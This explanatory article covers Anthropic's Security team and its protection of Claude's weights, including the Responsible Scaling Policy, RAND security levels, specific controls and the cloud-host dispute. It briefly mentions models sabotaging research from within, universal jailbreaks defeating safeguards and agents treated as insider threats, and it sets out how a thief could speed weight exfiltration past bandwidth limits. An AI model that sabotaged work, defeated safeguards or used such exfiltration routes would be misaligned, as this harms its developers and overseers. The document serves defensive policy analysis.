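# Anthropic's Security team and the protection of model weights

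## The first team and the first promises, 2023 to mid-2024

Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, develops the Claude family of language models. Its Security team protects the company's offices, computers and data, and above all Claude's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. In April 2023 Anthropic hired its first chief information security officer (CISO). Over the next year or so, it made its first public promises about protecting the weights, and RAND, an American research institute, drew up a scale that outsiders could use to judge such promises.

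### Why the weights matter

A neural network consists of simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs become useful. After that the weights stay fixed, and running the model means passing text through them. The result of all the training is therefore a single file, which takes up terabytes for the largest models.

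Making that file is expensive, but using it is cheap. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief skips the data collection, research and training, and needs only some computing power and a description of the network's layout, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

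Anthropic has more control over misuse of Claude through its own service than over a stolen copy. A customer who wants help with a crime sends requests to computers that Anthropic controls, so the company can screen the requests, block the answers, close the account or change the model. A thief runs the copy on other machines, without these controls, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Anthropic can't recall the copy, and the thief can duplicate it at will. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the original stays in place. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing cases at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

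The weights file is terabytes in size, which makes it hard to move out of a network unnoticed. But a company cannot keep its only copy offline, because paying customers expect the model to answer over the internet at any hour.

Some people in the field thought protecting weights was pointless. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that it was "too late", because good weights were already free to download and people knew how to train more. A Stanford policy brief from the same period made the narrower point that there was still limited evidence that open models posed more risk than closed models or older technology. Anthropic's security chief agreed that the open models of the day were not his main worry, and Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said he was concerned about models roughly two years away. The disagreement was partly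 about forecasts, and Falcon's argument was incomplete, because the free release of older models does not give anyone the weights of newer ones. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took public comments on open weights in early 2024, and that July it advised the government to monitor them but not to restrict them for the time being.

### Jason Clinton's team

The first CISO, Jason Clinton, came from Google, where he had worked for more than a decade. According to a speaker biography from the data-security company Cohesity, his last role there was leading infrastructure security for the Chrome browser, defending it against advanced persistent threats. These are skilled groups, many of them working for governments, that break into a network and stay there. At Anthropic he was responsible for detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering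 and IT.

This was a lot of work for what VentureBeat described as a small team, at a company that then had roughly 300 employees. Clinton was one of three senior leaders who reported directly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about protecting "that one file", and that it received more security resources than anything else in the company. He said he was concerned more with non-proliferation than with trade secrets: he feared what criminals, terrorists or states might do with the model. He also complained that he could not hire AI security experts because there were none, so he looked for strong security engineers who were willing to learn.

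Clinton no longer runs the team. Anthropic's most recent publicly named CISO is Vitaly Gudanets. Hill reported in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets had been CISO at Netflix and that Clinton was staying on as Deputy CISO. The change dates from about autumn 2025. Clinton still spoke as CISO at a Las Vegas conference in about September 2025, and Gudanets, who joined Netflix in November 2021 according to the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, left after nearly four years. CyberCon's *Anthropic CISO session with Jason Clinton* (2026), a programme entry for a session on 16 October 2026, still listed Clinton as Deputy CISO.

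At about the same time, in October 2025, Anthropic put security under its new chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, along with product, infrastructure and the rest of engineering. In 2023 the head of security had reported directly to Amodei. The team was also growing, and The Stack reported openings in incident response, cloud security architecture and the security of containers and virtual machines, the software enclosures in which cloud programs run.

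### What Clinton predicted

Clinton has done much of the team's public speaking, and he likes to put dates on his forecasts. In April 2025, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *An Update from the LLM Scaling Laws Frontier*, he presented the one trend he bases them on, which is that the computing power that goes into AI models has grown about fourfold a year for 70 years. He reasons that if this growth continues, so will the gains in ability, for both attackers and defenders.

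In the VentureBeat interview he predicted that attackers would find software flaws far more easily, and that within "a year, maybe two years" everyone would move from monthly to daily patching. The two years ended at the end of 2025. He was right that flaws would become easier to find, as Anthropic (2026) wrote in October 2026 that finding vulnerabilities was "easier than ever". The shift to daily patching has been slower than he expected. In the same announcement, the company conceded that Project Glasswing, in which its partners had uncovered many flaws, had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

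A second forecast, which Clinton made in April 2025, was that AI "virtual employees" with their own memories, roles and company passwords could be a year away (Nolan, 2025, *AI employees with 'memories' and company passwords are a year away*). That date has also passed, and the forecast looks at least half right. Anthropic's *Secure the Advantage* (2026), the notice for a talk he gave in May 2026, described security chiefs under pressure to approve uses of AI agents that had not existed six months before. But an agent with carefully limited access is still some way from a virtual employee with a name and an email account.

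Clinton (2025) gave his fullest account of the problem in a Las Vegas talk, *Securing the AI-Powered Future*. He observed that people gather permissions over the years as their colleagues come to trust them, and that an agent with a memory and many tools will do much the same. A security team should therefore treat an agent as it would a possible insider threat. He favoured detection over prevention because companies are deploying agents too fast for prevention to keep up. A team would build a profile of an agent's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when the agent departs from it. He also predicted that the first start-ups offering an AI teammate would appear in eight or nine months, a period that ended by the middle of 2026. Claude then wrote 80 to 90% of Anthropic's code, and he said the share might reach 98% in 18 months, or by about March 2027.

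### *Frontier Model Security*, July 2023

Three months after Clinton arrived, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that advanced models could upset the balance of economic and military power between states, and so needed far more protection than is usual for commercial technology. It made three proposals for securing them.

Anthropic's most specific proposal was two-party control, which it later called two-party authorization. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. An engineer who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only with two keys held by different people. It wanted the rule applied to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and it argued that young companies without large budgets could manage it.

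This protects against a single dishonest employee and against an outsider who has taken over a single account. It fails if two people conspire, or if the second approves without looking. Clinton later said in Las Vegas that a similar practice, having a second engineer review each code change, was "maybe 25% effective" because people see something complicated and click to approve. Requests for access are shorter than code and easier to judge, but the same habit could weaken this check too.

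Anthropic's second proposal was to build models under two existing software standards. The Secure Software Development Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of sound practices for writing software. Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, sets rules for showing where software came from and that nobody has altered it along the way. Anthropic wrote that together they would give each model a chain of custody from the deployed system back to its developer. This mainly protects against tampering, but it also helps indirectly against theft by making it harder for an attacker to get in through an altered software component.

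The third proposal was for the government to treat AI laboratories somewhat like critical infrastructure, perhaps as a special part of the IT sector, so that companies and agencies would share information about attackers as banks already do. Anthropic also suggested that the federal government could enforce the first two measures without a new law by requiring them of any AI company or cloud provider that sold to it. Since many laboratories rent their computers from American cloud providers, this would have almost the same effect as general regulation. A 2021 executive order had already used purchasing requirements to influence the software industry.

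The document was a plan. Anthropic wrote that it was still "in the process of implementing" the practices, and it gave no deadlines and named no attacker that the measures would stop. Anthropic's later answer to the British government on the same subject, *Security controls including securing model weights*, consists of a few sentences and a link to the July text.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

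Eight weeks later, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic published a more binding document, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The policy addressed the risk that people might use a model to cause large-scale devastation, for instance with a biological weapon, and the risk that a model might cause it by acting on its own against its designers' intentions (Anthropic, 2023).

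The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels that govern how laboratories handle dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the precautions. Anthropic placed the Claude of 2023 at ASL-2, the baseline. For ASL-3, it promised security strong enough that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at considerable expense. Staff would learn the details of training methods only if their work required it.

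Anthropic backed these terms with a commitment to pause further scaling, delay the release of new models, or both, if its models grew more capable faster than it could put the matching precautions in place. On paper, a shortfall in security could therefore hold up the whole company. But Anthropic had written the rules itself and could change them. It also acknowledged that the upper levels dealt with systems nobody had yet built, and spoke of "building the airplane while flying it".

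The RSP's biggest weakness was that it set a security goal without explaining how to meet it. RAND wrote in 2024 that the RSP and similar voluntary policies named the attackers a company should keep out but did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so. Anthropic later supplied much of the missing detail in its ASL-3 Security Standard.

### Pledges shared with other companies

Anthropic made several promises jointly with its competitors, in much looser language that did not specify how much security was enough. At the White House on 21 July 2023, it and six other companies pledged to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Five days later it founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Anthropic and fifteen other companies repeated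 the pledge on weights and agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

Governments also considered making some of this compulsory. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to tell the federal government who held the models' weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, the bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against theft and write safety plans. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024 and, after the bill was amended, wrote in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

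### RAND's five security levels

RAND gave companies and governments a common measure. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, according to the report's methods chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Of the 32, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had worked at one before, so much of the evidence came from the industry under study. RAND thanks Clinton and others by name, but cautions that not every expert supports every conclusion.

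The researchers first sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. They then listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-ins. Attackers had already used nearly all of these methods somewhere. For each method and class of attacker, the experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. The researchers used these scores to sort defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each defence went into the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, and every level includes all the measures of those below it.

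| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Multiparty authorization, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
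| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The measures Anthropic proposed in July 2023 fall at different RAND security levels. RAND calls for NIST's software framework at SL2, approval by more than one person at SL3, and SLSA Level 3 only at SL4. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 security would stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states. That promise is close to SL3 but falls short of SL4, at which a system should defeat most ordinary state operations.

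The list of attack methods also covers a company's suppliers, and Anthropic had a small mishap with one of its own. On 22 January 2024 it learned that a contractor had mistakenly sent a third party a file about some Anthropic customers. VentureBeat reported that the file held account names and open credit balances from the end of 2023, but no payment details, prompts or answers from Claude. Anthropic blamed human error and said that nobody had breached its systems. No weights were involved, so the incident is little evidence of how well the company guarded them. It illustrates RAND's point that an outside firm can lose a company's information even when the company's own defences hold.

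The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and whether to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought such rate limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would be useless and a serious burden on legitimate work.

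RAND wrote that achieving the highest level, SL5, was "currently not possible." Its definition of SL5 requires only a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet, including specialized secure hardware that would let a model serve customers while keeping its weights out of reach. RAND expected parts of the work to take years and thought that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to finish it.

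## The ASL-3 standard and the controls behind it, October 2024 to June 2025

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first RSP with version 2.0 and specified much more clearly which thieves it meant to stop. It also changed the meaning of its safety levels. "ASL-3" had referred both to a class of dangerous models and to the precautions for them, but now referred only to the precautions. Separate "capability thresholds" determined when a model needed those precautions.

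Anthropic tied ASL-3 security to two capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crosses the second if it can fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

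### Which attackers the standard covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. They also include state-sponsored groups that use broad techniques not aimed at Anthropic in particular.

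The standard does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, whether they invent a new kind of attack or recruit someone inside. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic therefore undertakes to stop an intelligence agency that sends one fraudulent email to a thousand companies, but not the same agency when it designs an operation against Anthropic alone. In the first RSP, the company had at least promised to make theft expensive for states.

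Anthropic left these groups out because, it said, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, because the threshold concerns amateurs and a state's weapons programme already has experts. It is less convincing for a model that can do AI research, because a rival state's laboratories could make good use of such a model.

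Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria before it could declare the standard met. First, it had to map the likely attacks on the weights, using sources such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders use. Second, its defences had to follow established security frameworks and cover access, monitoring and the whole hardware and software supply chain. It expected this work to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. Third, it needed plans for audits, including simulated attacks by well-known outside experts. Fourth, it had to document how models would meet the same criteria on a partner's computers. This requirement later led to a dispute over cloud hosts.

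The audit criterion requires only plans to audit, not a passed audit. Under the RSP as it stood in spring 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether Anthropic has met the standard. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the company falls short, it must either find an equally strong temporary measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, or delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

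### The unwritten ASL-4 standard

Anthropic expected to need stronger security than ASL-3 later. In version 2.0 it wrote that a model able to automate AI research would probably require protection against theft by "state-level adversaries", especially if the model could dramatically accelerate progress. In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic named this level of protection the ASL-4 Security Standard and made it the minimum for a model that could cause such an acceleration, defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate in one year. It also expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

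Anthropic defined the standard only by its aim of stopping state-level attackers. It did not list which attackers were in or out of scope, gave no criteria or controls, and left the details to "a future update". It still had not supplied them when it abandoned the fixed standard in February 2026.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day Anthropic first activated ASL-3, said the company had broken that promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that the current policy did define the abilities that would trigger ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show whether a model was approaching ASL-4.

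The complaint is right about that promise, but Anthropic had dropped it in version 2.1 and said so in the changelog, arguing that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. Anthropic could still use the thresholds to check whether a new model needed more than ASL-3, because such a check measures the model's abilities and does not require a list of controls. But a company that waits for a model to cross the threshold before writing the standard has little time to build the defences, and RAND expected some of the work of defending against the strongest states to take years.

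### The insider change and the activation of ASL-3

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2, which changed a single footnote on insiders. The list of attackers in scope still included "internal employees", but the revised footnote excluded many of them.

| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promises to reduce | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk", from people without access to systems that process weights |
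| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | All sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised |

Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department with neither kind of access would not count.

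Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. As Crouse (2025) noted in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found them unnecessary. Besides security, ASL-3 included filters to stop customers from getting help with such weapons.

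The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the timing the next day. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees could access systems that process weights, and guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organized criminals without being protected against its own staff, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. He suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, but listed ways it might have remained compliant, such as temporary extra measures.

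Anthropic argued in the changelog that these insiders add little to the risks ASL-3 is meant to address. It said the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For models that automate research, the company worried mainly that a model might sabotage its work from within, which requires no theft. In its history of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision".

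The explanation is reasonable for weapons only if the thief keeps the stolen copy, since a copy that is sold or published would reach the large numbers of people that Anthropic was worried about. It is weaker for AI research because, as Greenblatt also argued, it leaves out what a less careful developer might do with a stolen model. The policy's wording keeps the criminals themselves in scope, which only partly answers his point about hijacked accounts. Whether Anthropic met the old standard before 14 May is still unknown. It dated its decision to use ASL-3 only to "the lead up" to the release.

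### How the main controls work

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the company's more than 100 new security controls. The company had considered six lines of attack. In four of them, an intruder gets in through employees' devices, the software supply chain, physical break-ins or coercion, or cloud servers. In the other two, an intruder who is already inside may try to expand a limited account's access and, finally, to steal the weights.

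Two-party authorization implements the two-key vault that Anthropic proposed in 2023. An employee who requests access to the weights must also log in with a physical security key. The permission expires automatically after a short time, so the security team has less to monitor. The rule also gives some protection against sophisticated insiders, a threat that Anthropic had just excluded from the standard.

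The physical key is a small device holding a secret code that never leaves it. When an employee logs in, the website sends a random number, and the device uses its secret to sign the number together with the site's address. A fake login page has a different address, so the signature it collects does not work on the real site. If an employee types a password into a fake page, however, a thief can use it seconds later. Hardware keys do not help once malware controls a laptop where the employee is already logged in. Anthropic also makes login sessions time out, which limits how long an intruder can use them.

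Binary allowlisting is meant to keep such malware from running. A binary is a program in a form that a computer can execute. Traditional antivirus software blocks only programs known to be harmful, whereas an allowlist blocks every program the company has not approved. Before a program starts, the laptop typically checks its digital fingerprint or its maker's signature against the list. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the laptop blocks the malware and shows an error message. Anthropic claims only that this control, together with software that watches for suspicious behaviour, stops "less sophisticated malware". A more skilled attacker can misuse an approved program or tamper with a program before the company approves it.

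To make tampering harder, Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team for each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 also included sweeping its offices for listening devices and setting up decoys, including fake model weights, that would raise an alarm when an intruder touched them.

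By May 2025, 5.2% of employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the bottom of the expected range. Outside specialists had audited the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company's security certifications had also required audits, and it hired testers to attack its systems. But Anthropic published few results from this work, so readers could not verify much of the controls' effectiveness. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as a remaining task, so some people or systems could still get around them.

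### Slowing the weights on their way out

Anthropic regarded most of these controls as good practice borrowed from other companies, but considered egress bandwidth control more experimental. This control limits how fast data can leave the environment where the weights are kept. Because the weights are a large file, the limit makes them slower to steal.

The time a thief needs to steal a file is its size divided by the transfer speed. As an illustration, with figures that are not Anthropic's, a 2-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes to steal at 1 gigabyte a second and about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

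The extra time helps only if someone notices the theft, because a thief left undisturbed for 23 days still gets the entire file. If the security team discovers the leak after a week, it can cut the connection when the thief has about 0.6 terabytes, less than a third of the weights. At the higher speed, the thief would have finished a week before the discovery. Anthropic therefore combines the speed limit with monitoring for unusual traffic, so its systems can block suspicious transfers.

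The margin can also shrink. If a thief finds ten separate routes out, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes a little over two days instead of 23. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, cuts the original 23 days to less than six. Claude's answers also have to leave the environment, so a patient thief could hide stolen data in that steady, legitimate traffic. RAND's experts had disagreed about whether such rate limits were worthwhile.

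In May 2025 Anthropic's limits were not yet tight enough to do all this. Anthropic called them "preliminary" and expected that "over time" they would make it very hard for a thief to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Setting the limits had already forced Anthropic to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect intruders. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step towards that.

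### Confidential inference

A computer can keep weights encrypted in storage and while they travel over a network, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, which explains how to run a trained model, a process called inference, so that the machine's owner can't see the weights or the user's data.

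The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer. This area can be an entire virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software that shares a physical server with others. Whoever runs the server can normally look into its virtual machines, but with a trusted virtual machine, the hardware encrypts the memory and keeps out even the server's own operating system. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, developers had to write special software for early versions of the technology but not for trusted virtual machines, because these otherwise work much like ordinary ones.

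The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage while a separate key service holds the key. When the trusted machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs a statement containing the fingerprint. The key service checks the statement and, if the software is the approved version, sends the key in a form that only this machine can read. The machine then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area. A user's device can also encrypt a question, which the machine decrypts only inside the sealed area before sending back an encrypted answer. In a simpler variant, the weights are still protected, but the cloud company decrypts the question first and can read the user's data.

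The chips that do most of the calculation need protection too. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data in their own private memory. With other chips, designers can treat the whole virtual machine, including the attached chip, as the sealed area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second approach leaves data unencrypted on its way to the chip and gives attackers an entire operating system to probe for flaws.

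The signed statement, called an attestation, proves that a particular program is running in a genuine trusted environment, as long as the hardware is sound and nobody has stolen the signing key. It does not prove that the program is harmless, because approved software with a bug still produces a valid attestation. The companies involved therefore have to inspect the source code and check that the running program was built from it.

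The key service is another weak point. If it belongs to an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can change the access rules and decrypt the weights without touching the sealed machine. For the strongest protection, the paper proposes creating the key inside the sealed area and never letting it out. Such a system could keep the weights even from Anthropic's own staff, including the insiders the company had excluded from the ASL-3 standard's scope in May. But the design only covers running finished models, so it would not protect weights during training or in a careless backup.

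The white paper presented a "reference design", and Irregular described the project as a research collaboration. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a similar system, notes that Google and Apple had already built working services, while Anthropic offered a high-level overview "without a deployable implementation". *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic is building such a system and puts the probability that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027 at about 70%.

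## Outside judgments and the question of state attackers, 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this probably violated Anthropic's own policy. Several Anthropic employees took part in the exchange that followed, which is the most detailed public test of the ASL-3 Security Standard's wording.

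### The dispute over cloud hosts

Habryka reasoned that weights can be no safer than the companies whose machines hold them. Customers could use Claude in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so he inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centres. He took the newly announced deal with Microsoft to mean that copies were going to Microsoft too.

Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised a high level of protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought these three companies could field such teams. With a senior executive's backing, a team could alter the access logs or redirect the traffic for a new copy of Claude to a different machine. It would then have unlimited physical access to the hardware, which is often enough to read the weights from memory. Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference as a sign that most data centres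 lacked the necessary protections.

He also considered the standard's exception for about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. He thought it did not apply, because a company can steal from its own server racks without state backing or a newly discovered flaw. And if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, so many other organizations would also count that the total would be well above ten.

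Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told him that even this estimate was far-fetched, since theft would be a felony and Microsoft would lose much more than it could gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises its chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the share price, so the theft is worthwhile unless getting caught would cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. He agreed that stealing Claude was a bad bet at the time. But Anthropic had promised a certain strength of defence against a class of attackers,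 however tempted they might be.

Clinton, by then Deputy CISO, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed Claude, including the cloud. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka then asked by email whether this meant that no cloud company could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change, which took sophisticated insiders out of scope, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said that the May change put the attack out of scope, and he doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

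The dispute depends first on who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and at most its contractors, which would leave a spy at Amazon in scope. Karnofsky took it to mean people with authorized access, wherever they worked, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The policy never defines "insider", though it lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope and sorts insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights".

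Karnofsky's reading does not fully clear Anthropic either. He said he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy referred to systems. He believed that fewer such people worked at the partners than at Anthropic. Under that reading, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic still has to be able to stop that manager. If the exception instead covers everyone who can reach the machines, Anthropic has kept its commitment, but the exception is very large. Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100.

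The other half of the dispute is whether a spy at a cloud company could get the weights out. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which give Amazon's staff no way to log in and look at a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it, and that a mildly sophisticated team could probably get the weights out of a typical rack. The two were partly talking about different attacks, since Nitro mainly protects against staff who work through Amazon's systems, while Habryka had in mind people who tamper with the machine itself.

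Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know which machines run Claude, whether those machines encrypt their memory, or who at the partners may access the weights. The ASL-3 criterion on partners' computers required Anthropic to document these arrangements, so it should have records of much of this, but it has not published them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the criterion in a comparison of twelve companies.

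Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording. Few readers would guess that "insider" includes an executive at a competitor, and he was 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. His claim that the theft would be easy is an informed guess. He was even less sure of his suspicion that Microsoft's data centres were weak enough to let in ordinary criminals as well. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version, and that he had come to doubt whether such detailed promises were a good idea. Three months later, Anthropic replaced the fixed standard.

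### Copies on classified networks

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said that agencies were already using them in classified environments. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet and their operators hold security clearances, so a criminal gang would find a copy there harder to reach than one in a commercial data centre. But Anthropic's staff have less freedom to inspect these systems, so the company has to rely more on the government and its contractors to notice a theft. Intelligence agencies hostile to the United States would also have reasons to attack these networks even if Claude were not on them.

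The deployments became part of a political fight in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order. The episode also raises a practical problem that the cloud dispute did not, because someone has to delete the copy of the weights when such a customer stops using a model, and Anthropic may have no way to check that they did.

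### Ratings, certificates and bounties

Several organizations grade AI companies on safety, and Anthropic usually comes first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave it a C+ in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts grades companies on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, but gives no separate mark for security. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire, which gives the panel some information that was not public before.

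SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies on how well their published policies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, the highest score of the five companies it rated, but still described it as weak. Security is one part of the score. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, addressed theft more directly by rating how well companies are preparing for the most capable attackers, but it also relied on public information. A company can do well in such ratings by writing a clear policy, and neither rater inspected the systems that hold Claude's weights.

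Auditors can see Anthropic's internal controls. Anthropic has a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an accounting firm checks whether a company's controls worked as described over several months. It also holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which requires a company to identify its risks, assign someone to deal with each, and review the results. An auditor might pick 30 access requests from the past half-year and check that a second person approved each one. Such checks are useful because controls that exist only on paper are a common weakness.

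But the auditor does not try to steal anything, and neither standard specifies how strong an attacker the controls must withstand. A company could pass with controls that would stop a careless employee but hardly slow down an intelligence agency. The certificates are also too common to distinguish between laboratories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification.

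Anthropic pays bounties to outside researchers who report flaws in its software. These researchers attack real systems, but only those the company has opened to testing. They can't bribe an engineer, walk into a data centre or spend a year inside the network. Anthropic has run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks, but these test Claude's safeguards and have little to do with the weights. Bounties also don't deter every criminal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

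### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

Google DeepMind ties its security goals to the RAND levels. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends Security Level 2+ for models that could add to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The previous version recommended plain SL2, as METR's comparison shows. The company recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. It reserves SL4, the first RAND level designed to stop most state operations, for a model that can replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers at about the same cost.

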